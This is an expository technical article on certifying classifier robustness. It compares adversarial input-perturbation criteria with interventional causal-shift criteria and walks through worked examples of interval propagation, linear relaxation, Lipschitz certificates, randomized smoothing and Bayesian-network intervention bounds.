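# How robustness certification depends on the choice between adversarial and interventional criteria

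## What a robustness certificate claims

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a machine-learning model keeps a stated property, such as giving the right answer, under every change in a stated set. Some certificates cover small changes to one input at a time, such as a slight change to every pixel in a photograph. Others cover changes to the process that produces all the inputs, such as a hospital starting to order more blood tests, which alters its patients' records. The literature uses "robust" for both, so a reader who sees "certified robust" in an abstract has to check which kind of change the proof covers.

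### Classifiers, distances and causal models

Nearly all of this work concerns classifiers, functions f that take an input x, made up of measurements called features, and return a label. For an image, the features are pixel brightnesses and the label might be "cat". For a patient, the features might be age and test results, and the label a diagnosis. Developers fit the classifier to training examples, then measure its accuracy on a test set of separate examples whose true labels y they know. Standard theory assumes that both sets are drawn from one probability distribution P over pairs (x, y). Test accuracy therefore estimates how often f will be right on further draws from P, but does not guarantee accuracy on any other distribution.

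Calling an alteration small requires a way to measure distance. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each feature. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change in any single feature. The two can differ a lot. If every pixel of a 784-pixel image changes by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the ℓ∞ distance from the original is 0.1 and the ℓ2 distance is 2.8.

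Changes to a data-generating process need a description of that process, and a causal model supplies one. It is a graph of which variables cause which, together with a mechanism for each variable, meaning the rule or probability table that produces it from its direct causes. An intervention is a change to one or more mechanisms. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, work through a hospital example. A model predicts whether a patient has a disease (Y) from the patient's age (A), whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test (O), and the result if there is one (L). Doctors tend to order the test for people who seem ill, so the order is a clue even before the result comes back, and a model trained on the hospital's records can pick it up. If age influences disease, age and disease influence the order, and the result depends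 on the order and the disease, the joint distribution is the product

> P(A) · P(Y | A) · P(O | A, Y) · P(L | O, Y).

A new testing policy is modelled as replacing P(O | A, Y), which assumes that the other factors stay the same. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, state this assumption for a single cause and effect. If the mechanism that turns the cause into the effect changes, there is no reason to expect the distribution of the cause to change at the same time. The choice of factors also matters. Thams and colleagues point out that one could instead shift P(O | Y) while holding fixed the distribution of age and test result given O and Y. That shift is mathematically valid, but it changes the population's age distribution, which a testing policy does not do.

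An intervention doesn't have to be intentional. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) counts drifting tastes as an intervention, along with a mismatch between a carefully controlled training set and the data a model receives in use.

Two hospital studies indicate the size of the effect. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, trained a model to diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, at a hospital where 11% of patients received a particular test. The model was slightly less accurate at a second hospital with similar patients, 23% of whom received the test. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied a model that predicted deaths in a Toronto hospital. After the number of BNP tests, a blood test used for heart failure, changed there, the model's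 performance fell more for some patient groups than it had in the sepsis study. For patients with nervous-system diseases, its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a patient who dies above one who survives, fell by 0.26. This is an association, because hospital records cannot fully separate the effect of the testing change from that of other changes in the same years.

### Proving and testing

A robustness test looks for a harmful change and reports whether it found one. For individual inputs, this usually means running an attack, an optimisation procedure that searches for a nearby x′ that the classifier gets wrong. A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust at that input, and *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) calls the altered input a witness to the failure of robustness. If an attack fails, a better one might still succeed.

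In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) explain that an attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case error and a certificate gives an upper bound. Their network for reading handwritten digits misclassified 4.2% of unaltered test images, and they proved that no attack moving each pixel by at most 0.1 could push the error above 35%. Its certified accuracy at ε = 0.1, the share of test images it provably classifies correctly under any such attack, was therefore at least 65%. Some of the remaining 35% may be just as safe, but the proof method is too coarse to show it. Papers now commonly report both certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) does so using AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks. Accuracy under AutoAttack can never be lower than certified accuracy.

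A missing certificate is weak evidence of fragility. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) treats robustness and certifiability as logically independent. Heavy data augmentation may produce a model that is hard to fool but offers no way to prove it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify because the distance from an input to its decision boundary has a simple formula, but that distance may be tiny.

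Subbaswamy and colleagues offer a method for testing robustness to interventions. The user lists which variables may shift and which must keep their distribution, and the procedure estimates accuracy on the worst subpopulation of a chosen size. They checked the method against the second hospital. In the worst 39% of the original patients, the testing rate was 23%, the same as at that hospital, and the estimated accuracy roughly matched the model's accuracy there. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one model and one pair of hospitals. The output is still an estimate, because its confidence interval is valid only for large samples and only if the statistical models inside the procedure converge fast enough.

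### Stable and correct predictions

Brau and colleagues define a certificate as a radius around an input x within which the model's prediction stays the same. This does not guarantee that the prediction is correct. They note that a model that is confidently wrong at x can still have a valid certificate, in which case it makes the same wrong prediction everywhere within that radius.

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in use by what they compare the new prediction f(x′) with: the old prediction f(x), the true label of the original input, or the true label of the altered input. All three agree if the classifier was right about the original input and the true label is the same throughout the neighbourhood. Both conditions are often reasonable for image changes too faint to see. They are less reasonable for a benefit with an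 income threshold, where a small change in income can change the right answer. A classifier that gives the same answer on both sides of the threshold passes the stability requirement but is wrong on one side. Diochnos and colleagues found that the definitions lead to significantly different bounds for some simple learning problems, and they argue for comparing with the true label of the altered input.

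*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) explains that one usually cannot measure error against the true label of a perturbed input x′ because that label is unavailable, so it compares f(x′) with the original label y instead. Certified accuracy follows the same convention. Since x belongs to its own neighbourhood, requiring f(x′) = y throughout the neighbourhood means that f must classify x correctly and give the same prediction throughout the neighbourhood.

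### The five parts of a claim

What a certificate establishes depends on five things.

1. **The system.** Sometimes this is a bare network and sometimes a modified one. Randomized smoothing, for example, builds a new classifier that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, and the proof covers the vote rather than the network underneath.
2. **The property protected.** It may be the stability of one prediction, its correctness, accuracy over a population, or a narrower rate such as false positives.
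3. **The allowed changes.** Nothing follows for changes outside the set. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which certifies classifiers against shifts learned by a generative model, concedes that a mismatch between the formal description and reality is common and often unavoidable. A set can also be too generous. In the hospital example of Thams and colleagues, if the testing policy may change without limit, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones.
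4. **The timing of the choice.** An attacker can look at each input and tailor the alteration to it. A hospital sets one policy, which then applies to whoever comes through the door.
5. **The assumptions.** A figure computed on a test set carries over to future inputs only if they come from the same distribution. *Available Guardrails* (2026) shows what happens otherwise, for a system that sorts user requests and may decline to answer. When requests outside its scope rose to 30% of traffic, the precision of a policy fixed beforehand fell to 0.753. Reweighting the data to the new mixture brought it back to 0.935, with the system answering fewer than half of the requests. Claims about interventions also assume that the causal graph is right.

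A robustness framework is the choice of criterion together with the allowed changes, the property and the assumptions.

### The two criteria

The adversarial criterion asks how often a classifier is right on an input and on everything near it. Its score is

> R_adv(f, ε) = the probability, over (x, y) drawn from P, that f(x′) = y for all x′ within distance ε of x.

The interventional criterion takes an intervention set 𝓘, the distributions that result from the allowed changes to mechanisms, and asks for accuracy under the worst of them:

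> R_int(f, 𝓘) = the minimum, over distributions P′ in 𝓘, of the probability, over (x, y) drawn from P′, that f(x) = y.

R_adv reduces to ordinary accuracy when ε = 0, and R_int does when P is the only member of 𝓘. Otherwise, the worst case in R_adv is inside the probability, so the most damaging alteration to each patient's record is chosen after that patient is drawn, whereas in R_int it is outside, so the most damaging policy is fixed before patients are drawn from the resulting population.

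In a simplified version of the hospital example, suppose 10% of patients have the disease, and doctors order the test for 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. The record codes a test order as 1 and no order as 0, and a classifier diagnoses the disease when this value is above a cut-off of 0.5. Its accuracy is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.90. Changing the recorded value by up to ε = 0.3 cannot move a 0 or a 1 past the cut-off, so R_adv is also 0.90. Now let the intervention set contain every policy that tests between 10% and 50% of healthy patients and leaves everything else unchanged. Accuracy is lowest when 50% are tested, so R_int is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54.

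The gap between R_adv and R_int depends on the sets as much as on the criteria. When ε is raised to 1, any record can flip, so R_adv falls to zero. R_int stays at 0.54 because even the worst allowed policy leaves half of the healthy patients untested.

### Where the criteria came from

The adversarial criterion began in computer security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradients to alter malicious PDF files until malware detectors failed to detect them. In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported a similar weakness in image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and named the altered inputs "adversarial examples". Random noise was a poor test for this weakness. Classifiers still labelled about half of the digit images correctly when the images were so noisy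 that people could hardly read them, but far smaller changes, chosen by optimisation, reduced accuracy to zero.

Researchers then proposed defences, but stronger attacks broke many of them. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) describes several such cases and argues for guarantees that hold even against an attacker who knows the whole classifier. That paper and concurrent work by Raghunathan and colleagues presented early certified defences for neural networks.

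The interventional criterion comes from the study of distribution shift, the difference between the population a model was trained on and the one it is used on. Schölkopf and colleagues gave a causal account of this shift in 2012, crediting earlier work by Storkey (2009) and by Pearl and Bareinboim (2011). Wang, Lyle and Kwiatkowska (2021) later formalized the problem in *Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions*. They defined interventional robustness as the maximum probability of a chosen bad event over a set of interventions. If the event is a wrong prediction, R_int is one minus that maximum. Their interventions can change a causal model's probability tables or its arrows.

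Wang and colleagues give the example of a car insurer that offers a discount to drivers who take a driving class. The discount leads more risk-seeking drivers to sign up, so having taken the class is no longer the sign of caution it used to be. Wang and colleagues argue that guarantees about the neighbourhood of a single input cannot describe many such shifts, and they compute guaranteed bounds for these shifts with algorithms designed for causal models.

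The meaning of a "certified robust" result depends on the framework. The toy classifier scores 90% under one criterion and 54% under the other, and changing the criterion can even reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Anyone comparing published certificates has to know when a bound proved in one framework implies anything in another, and whether the bound's assumptions hold where the model will be used.

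## How certificates against input perturbations are computed

A classifier usually scores each class and returns the one with the highest score. Its margin at an input is the score of the correct class minus the highest of the other scores, so a positive margin means a correct answer. Certifying an input under the adversarial criterion means showing that the margin stays positive throughout the perturbation set, which is usually every point within distance ε of the input.

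A network small enough to work by hand shows how the main methods do this. It has two inputs and two neurons, and each neuron applies a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

> score of class A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
>
> score of class B = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

At the input (1, 0.5), the scores are 1.5 and 0.5. Suppose the correct class is A, so the margin is 1. Near this input, A wins whenever x₂ is positive, so the predicted class cannot change until x₂ has dropped by 0.5. The true robust radius is therefore 0.5 in both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distances. Nobody can find the radius by inspection for a network with millions of neurons, so certification methods compute a lower bound on it instead.

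### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces every number in the network with a range guaranteed to contain it. With ε = 0.2 in the ℓ∞ distance, x₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.7. Then x₁ + x₂ lies between 1.1 and 1.9, and x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.9. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLUs change nothing. Class A scores at least 1.1 and class B at most 0.9, which proves that the predicted class cannot change.

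At ε = 0.4, IBP fails to certify the network, even though the network is robust at this radius. x₁ + x₂ can be as low as 0.7 and x₁ − x₂ as high as 1.3, so the lower bound on the margin is −0.6. This bound is too loose because it combines class A's lowest score, which requires x₁ = 0.6, with class B's highest score, which requires x₁ = 1.4, and no single input has both values. Intervals do not account for the two neurons sharing their inputs, and the error grows with every layer. On this network, IBP certifies only radii below 0.25, half the true limit of 0.5.

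The result is a proof about the network itself, valid at every point of an ℓ∞ box, with no probability of error. Producing it takes roughly as much computation as running the network twice.

IBP is so loose that it certifies almost nothing about an ordinarily trained network, so developers train networks to suit it by penalising the worst margin that the intervals allow. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, observe that the best current methods for ℓ∞ still use intervals rather than tighter bounds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* cites two explanations from earlier work: tighter bounds make the objective discontinuous and hard to optimise, and training with intervals produces networks on which intervals stay fairly tight. The leading methods combine the interval penalty with a penalty for errors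 on attacked examples. One of them, MTL-IBP, takes a weighted average of the two.

Training a network for certification lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. In one comparison in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, a network trained only on attacked images classified 73.55% of unaltered test images correctly, while a network with the same architecture trained to be certifiable at ε = 8/255 classified 53.69% correctly.

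### Linear relaxation and branch and bound

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. If the number z entering a ReLU lies between a negative value l and a positive value u, the output never rises above the straight line joining the two ends of the graph:

> ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

At ε = 0.4 the number entering class B's neuron lies between −0.3 and 1.3, so B's score is at most 0.8125(x₁ − x₂ + 0.3). The number entering class A's neuron is always positive, so A's score is exactly x₁ + x₂. Subtracting gives

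> margin ≥ 0.1875x₁ + 1.8125x₂ − 0.24375.

The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.1, where it equals 0.05. This is positive, so it gives a certificate, whereas intervals gave −0.6. The result improves because x₁ raises both scores, so its effect mostly cancels in their difference.

At ε = 0.45 the same calculation gives −0.1, which settles nothing. Branch and bound then splits the problem at the neuron whose sign is uncertain:

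- If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, both neurons are active and the margin is exactly 2x₂, which is at least 0.1.
- If x₁ − x₂ < 0, class B scores zero and the margin is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.6.

The margin is positive in both cases, so the certificate holds. A single linear relaxation certifies this network up to a radius of about 0.42, and branch and bound certifies every radius below the true value of 0.5.

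A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves that the input is robust or produces a counterexample. IBP and linear relaxation are incomplete when used alone, because they can end with "unknown". Complete verification can be slow. A network with k uncertain neurons may require checking up to 2ᵏ cases, and the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance quickly. In practice, users set a time limit, and a complete verifier that reaches it also ends with "unknown".

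The leading tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN. Many different straight lines are valid lower bounds for an uncertain ReLU, and some give a better final result, so the α stage adjusts them by gradient ascent. The β stage feeds the conditions created by each split back into the bound calculation, which runs on graphics processors. The tool won this year's verification competition (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). In the main track it proved 1,982 properties, found counterexamples to 1,182 and returned one incorrect result.

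Even so, the checks take a lot of computing time. Kaulen and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to check networks trained with two methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the checks took 1,311 hours for one method and 1,585 for the other. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 and 227 hours and did not change how the two methods compared.

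Like IBP, a complete verifier proves properties of the network itself with no probability of error. Researchers mostly use complete verifiers for ℓ∞ perturbations, but other input sets are possible. One benchmark in the competition, "Real-world distribution shifts", attaches a generative model to a digit classifier. The task is to prove that the classifier is right on a whole range of sheared versions of an image. Despite the benchmark's name, each proof concerns one image, so it falls under the adversarial criterion and does not bound accuracy over a changed population.

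### Lipschitz certificates

A Lipschitz certificate needs no search around the input. A network's scores have Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never moves the vector of scores by more than L × d. In the ℓ2 distance, moving the scores by some amount can shrink the gap between the top two by at most √2 times that amount, since one score may fall while the other rises. The prediction therefore cannot change within

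> r = (top score − second score)/(√2 × L).

In the toy network, moving the input by d moves the pair (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) by exactly √2 × d, and the ReLUs never increase a distance. So L = √2 and r = 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5, which happens to be the exact value.

The Lipschitz constant L of a real network is rarely easy to find. The usual way to bound it is to multiply the Lipschitz constants of the layers, but the product can be far too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. But each layer has constant 2, so the product is 4, and the certified radius is a quarter of what the true constant would give.

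A large margin gives a large certified radius only if the Lipschitz constant L is also small. Brau and colleagues tracked how the margin changed around a CIFAR-10 image. For an ordinary ResNet-56, it fell from 10.2 to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A network built to have a small Lipschitz constant had a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

The remedy is to build the network from layers whose Lipschitz constants multiply to a tight bound. Orthogonal matrices work well because they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Keeping matrices orthogonal while training a large network used to be slow and numerically fragile. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, found a fast approximation that works because large networks learn in small steps, and they correct the accumulated error once per pass through the data. They also replaced convolutions, the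 usual way for an image network to combine neighbouring pixels, with plain shifts of the image. They proved that a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. The training objective also has to reward large margins, since otherwise the certificates are valid but close to zero.

These design rules exclude standard attention, the central operation in transformers. Brau and colleagues point out that it has no finite Lipschitz constant, and they know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

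For each input, a Lipschitz-based certificate takes one run of the network and a division to compute. It covers the network itself, usually against perturbations measured in ℓ2. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) reports that the check takes milliseconds per input. He also notes that such proofs, like most in robustness verification, assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round. Murray's method adds a bound on how far rounding can move the network's scores anywhere in the perturbation set.

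### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it works with any base classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of the input, runs the base classifier on many noisy copies and returns the most common prediction. The certificate applies to the resulting smoothed classifier, not to the base classifier.

Let pA be the probability that the base classifier returns the most common class on a noisy copy, and pB the probability that it returns the runner-up. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, restate the central theorem, which Cohen and colleagues published in 2019. The smoothed classifier gives the same answer at every point within ℓ2 distance

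> r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, so r = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64.

Brau and colleagues show that the formula is a Lipschitz certificate. Moving the input by a distance d moves the centre of the noise by d. If d is small compared with σ, the two distributions of noisy copies largely overlap, so the votes cannot change much. Φ⁻¹(pA) can fall by at most d/σ, and Φ⁻¹(pB) can rise by at most d/σ. In the example, the gap between them is 2.56 and closes by at most 4 for each unit of distance, so it stays positive at any distance below 0.64. The d/σ bounds hold whatever the internal structure of the base classifier.

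More noise gives a larger radius for the same probabilities, but it also makes the images harder to classify, which lowers pA.

Nobody knows pA and pB exactly, so the procedure estimates them by sampling. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 100 noisy copies to pick the likely winning class and a further 10,000 to estimate its probability. To allow for sampling error, the version of the formula in *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) uses a lower confidence bound on pA and an upper one on pB. The canaries paper allows an error probability of 0.001. At that setting, if 9,000 of the 10,000 copies are assigned to the winning class, the lower bound on pA is about 0.89, and the radius in the example drops from 0.64 to about 0.61. Even if all 10,000 are, the lower bound is only 0.9993, which limits the radius to about 3.2σ.

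For each input, there is up to a one in a thousand chance that an unrepresentative sample leads the procedure to issue a radius it should not have. Hu and colleagues consider even this error probability too high for security-critical uses. Lowering it takes more samples, and smoothing is already slow. Certifying one image takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network, which is why, according to Hu and colleagues, most studies certify at most 1,000 test images. The runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel. Smoothing also works with almost any architecture, which Cullen and colleagues consider a major advantage.

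An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy images, which would leave pA low. One can either train the classifier on noisy images or clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a generative model trained to remove noise, before passing it to an off-the-shelf classifier. The theorem still applies in the second case because the cleaning step is part of the base classifier. Hedayatnia and colleagues found that the diffusion model misestimates the noise, so the cleaned images differ from the ones the classifier was trained on. They searched for noise that produced especially misleading cleaned images and trained the classifier on those images, which raised certified accuracy on three standard image sets.

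### From single inputs to certified accuracy

Each of these methods gives a result for one input at a time. Certified accuracy at ε is the fraction of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Suppose a classifier labels four of five test images correctly, with certified radii of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, and mislabels the fifth, with a certified radius of 0.7. The fifth image doesn't count toward certified accuracy at any ε because its label is wrong. The classifier's ordinary accuracy is 80%, and its certified accuracy is 60% at ε = 0.25 and 40% at ε = 0.5.

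Lipschitz certificates and smoothing return a radius for each input, so one pass over the test set gives certified accuracy at every ε. Bound propagation and branch and bound give a yes-or-no result for a single ε and have to be run again for each new value. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, for instance, tries a grid of values from 0 to 16/255 and records the largest at which each image passes. An image passes when the lower bound on the gap between the correct class and every other class is positive.

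The toy network was robust at ε = 0.4 even though intervals failed to certify it, and the gap between robustness and certification can be very large in practice. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, AutoAttack failed to fool a network on 72.41% of CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 2/255, which allows each colour value to move by two steps on the 0–255 scale. The verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, so the paper records the certified accuracy as approximately zero. Ten images are a small sample, but the same happened with all five attack-trained networks in that comparison.

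Time limits can obscure which of two networks is more robust. Ladner and colleagues describe a seven-layer convolutional network with a certified accuracy of 66.04% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, and a wider version with 60.28%. The verifier ran out of time on 6.58% of the images for the first network and on 14.33% for the second. If those were the only unresolved cases, the first network's true robust accuracy lies between 66.04% and 72.62%, and the second's between 60.28% and 74.61%. The narrower network is easier to certify, but because these ranges overlap, either network could be more robust.

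### The best certified accuracies in 2026

The table gives the highest figures for certificates with no probability of error in the 2026 papers discussed here. MNIST consists of handwritten digits. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, and Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of it with 200 classes.

| Test set | Distance and ε | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images | Source |
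|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 98.53% | 99.25% | *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* |
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 93.98% | 98.85% | *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 66.04% | 83.54% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 40.39% | 54.84% | *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* |
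| Tiny ImageNet | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 28.35% | 41.89% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 81.7% | 92.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 55.2% | 63.6% | Hu and colleagues |
| Tiny ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 35.0% | 45.5% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 41.2% | 57.0% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | 22.4% | 41.0% | Hu and colleagues |

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 rows describe differently shaped perturbation sets, so their percentages are not directly comparable. The two LipNeXt results on CIFAR used extra training images from a diffusion model. Without them, the best LipNeXt result on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 was 73.2%.

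Progress has been faster on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, Raghunathan and colleagues could certify only 65% of test images in 2018, and the figure is now close to 100%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best ReLU network in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reaches 35.84%, only slightly above the 35.28% of plain interval training. The 40.39% in the table belongs to SortNet, an earlier network with a built-in Lipschitz bound, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also treats Lipschitz-based methods as clearly the best at this radius. Some of the small differences between ℓ∞ methods may also come from tuning. Kaulen and colleagues found that researchers commonly choose their training settings on the test set, and that choosing them on separate data gave worse results on CIFAR-10 every time.

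The table leaves out smoothing because smoothing certificates have a small probability of being wrong and the reported figures often come from a subset of the test images. Smoothing is still a strong option for ℓ2 distance. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names it and Lipschitz networks as the two leading approaches there. On ImageNet, the method in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) outperformed every method it was compared with except the diffusion-based ones, and it ran 9 to 12 times faster than those.

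The size of the largest network one can certify depends on the method. Smoothing has no size limit beyond the compute needed to run the network thousands of times. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) applies it to a large pretrained ImageNet classifier that is 88.6% accurate on unaltered images. This year, LipNeXt extended Lipschitz certificates to a network with two billion parameters, while most earlier systems had at most 32 million. On ImageNet at ε = 1, the larger network certified 22.4% of images, against 14.2% for an older one with 51 million parameters.

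Branch and bound is harder to summarise by network size. The largest network in this year's competition, an ImageNet classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, but some of its test problems alter only one pixel while others alter all 150,528 input values. The competition's vision transformers had only two or three layers and were about 60% accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Ladner and colleagues explain that the designers shrank them because transformers are so difficult to verify.

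## How certificates against causal interventions are computed

Certifying a classifier under the interventional criterion means bounding how often it fails in every population that the allowed interventions could produce. Methods for input perturbations work from the classifier and one input at a time, but a bound over populations also requires a model of the process that generates inputs and labels, because an intervention changes that process. Wang and colleagues showed how to compute such bounds when every variable in the causal model takes a limited number of values.

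### Interventions on a Bayesian network

Their causal models are Bayesian networks, each consisting of a graph and one probability table per variable. A variable's table has a row for each combination of values of its direct causes. In the hospital example, the table for the test order has a row for each combination of age group and disease status, and each row gives the probability that the doctor orders the test. The tables are the mechanisms, so an intervention replaces some of them.

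A parametric intervention changes the numbers in a table but not the arrows of the graph. The simplest kind fixes a variable at one value for everyone, for example by testing every patient. Others are more selective, such as testing only older patients. A structural intervention changes the arrows as well. If doctors start ordering the test based on a patient's occupation, the order has a new cause, which cannot be represented by changing the numbers in the old table. The only restriction is that the new graph must not contain a cycle.

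The user names the variables whose mechanisms may change. The intervention set 𝓘 contains every possible table for those variables, however different from the original.

To bring the classifier into the same model, Wang and colleagues add a node Ŷ for its prediction. The direct causes of Ŷ are the classifier's input features, and its table puts probability 1 on whatever the classifier outputs for those features. In this augmented network, any event that involves predictions and true labels has a probability. A false positive, for instance, is the event that Ŷ = 1 and Y = 0. For a bad event e, the interventional robustness quantity is

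> IntRob(𝓘, e) = the maximum, over all networks N′ in 𝓘, of the probability of e in N′.

A certificate is a proved upper bound on this number.

Although the set 𝓘 is infinite, the worst case can be found by checking finitely many interventions. The probability of e is linear in each table row when the other rows are fixed, and a linear function reaches its maximum at an extreme point. Some worst-case intervention therefore puts all the probability in each row on a single value. The number of these deterministic interventions still grows exponentially with the number of rows.

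Wang and colleagues prove that computing IntRob exactly is about as hard as maximum a posteriori (MAP) inference, which means finding the most probable combination of values for some of a network's variables given the values of others. One can rewrite either problem as the other without making the network much larger or more densely connected. Treewidth, the usual measure of connectedness, rises by at most 2 in one direction and at most doubles in the other. To turn IntRob into MAP, one adds a variable for each row of each changeable table, whose value determines the outcome in that row. Choosing the worst intervention then amounts to choosing values for these extra variables. Exact MAP inference is impractical on many large networks, so Wang and colleagues compute an upper and a lower bound on IntRob instead.

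### The upper bound

Their method rests on arithmetic circuits. An arithmetic circuit computes a probability through additions and multiplications, arranged so that it calculates shared parts only once. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with a network of three binary variables and a classifier:

- X is 1 with probability 0.5.
- W is the variable whose mechanism may change, and the intervention may make it depend on X.
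- Y, the true label, depends on W. It is 0 with probability 0.6 if W = 0 and with probability 0.2 if W = 1.
- The classifier predicts 1 if X or W (or both) is 1.

The bad event is a false positive. When X = 1, the classifier predicts 1 whatever W is. When X = 0, it predicts 1 only if W = 1. The probability of a false positive is therefore

> 0.5 × [P(W=1 | X=1) × 0.2 + P(W=0 | X=1) × 0.6] + 0.5 × [P(W=1 | X=0) × 0.2].

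To get an upper bound, the algorithm evaluates this expression with two changes. It sets every probability that the intervention controls to 1, and it replaces each sum over values of W with a maximum:

> 0.5 × max(0.2, 0.6) + 0.5 × max(0.2, 0) = 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.

Taking the maximum has the same effect as a deterministic intervention, which keeps one term of the sum at full weight and removes the others. Here the worst intervention sets W to 0 when X = 1 and to 1 when X = 0. It produces false positives 40% of the time, so the bound is exact.

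The upper bound can be invalid if the circuit branches on variables in the wrong order. If it branched on W before X, the algorithm would use one value of W for everyone. The probability is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 with W = 0 and 0.2 with W = 1, so the algorithm would return 0.3, which is below the true worst case of 0.4. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues require the circuit to branch on a changeable variable only after its direct causes, including any that a structural intervention adds. They prove that with this ordering the algorithm never returns less than IntRob, for both parametric and structural interventions.

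The algorithm can return more than the true worst case. Suppose the intervention may change how often W is 1 but cannot make W depend on X. The true worst case is now 0.3, with W always 0. A circuit that branches on X first still returns 0.4, because it chooses W separately for each value of X. *Robustness Guarantees for Credal Bayesian Networks via Constraint Relaxation over Probabilistic Circuits* (Wijk, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2022) shows that the algorithm returns the exact worst case for a more permissive problem, in which the mechanism of each changeable variable may respond to every variable earlier in the circuit's order. Several orders are often valid, and each gives a correct upper bound, so one can try several and keep the lowest bound. In the example, branching on W first is valid when W has no causes, and it gives exactly 0.3.

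For a realistic network, the full formula has too many terms to list, because it needs one for every combination of values of all the variables. Wang and colleagues instead write the network as one logical formula and the classifier as another, join the two, and pass the result to an existing compiler that looks for shared structure. They then replace each "or" in the compiled formula with a sum and each "and" with a product to get a circuit. In the worst case, the circuit's size grows exponentially with the treewidth of the joint formula. Computing an upper bound then takes a single pass through the circuit. If the circuit follows the causal order for all variables, it also works for parametric interventions on any subset of them, and the user only changes which probabilities to set to 1.

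### The lower bound

Any single intervention gives a lower bound on IntRob, just as a successful attack gives a lower bound on worst-case error under input perturbations. To find a damaging intervention, Wang and colleagues treat the problem as a game. Each row of each changeable table is a player that picks one value, and all the players share the same payoff, the probability of the bad event. The players take turns switching to whichever value raises the payoff most, and the search stops when no single switch raises it further.

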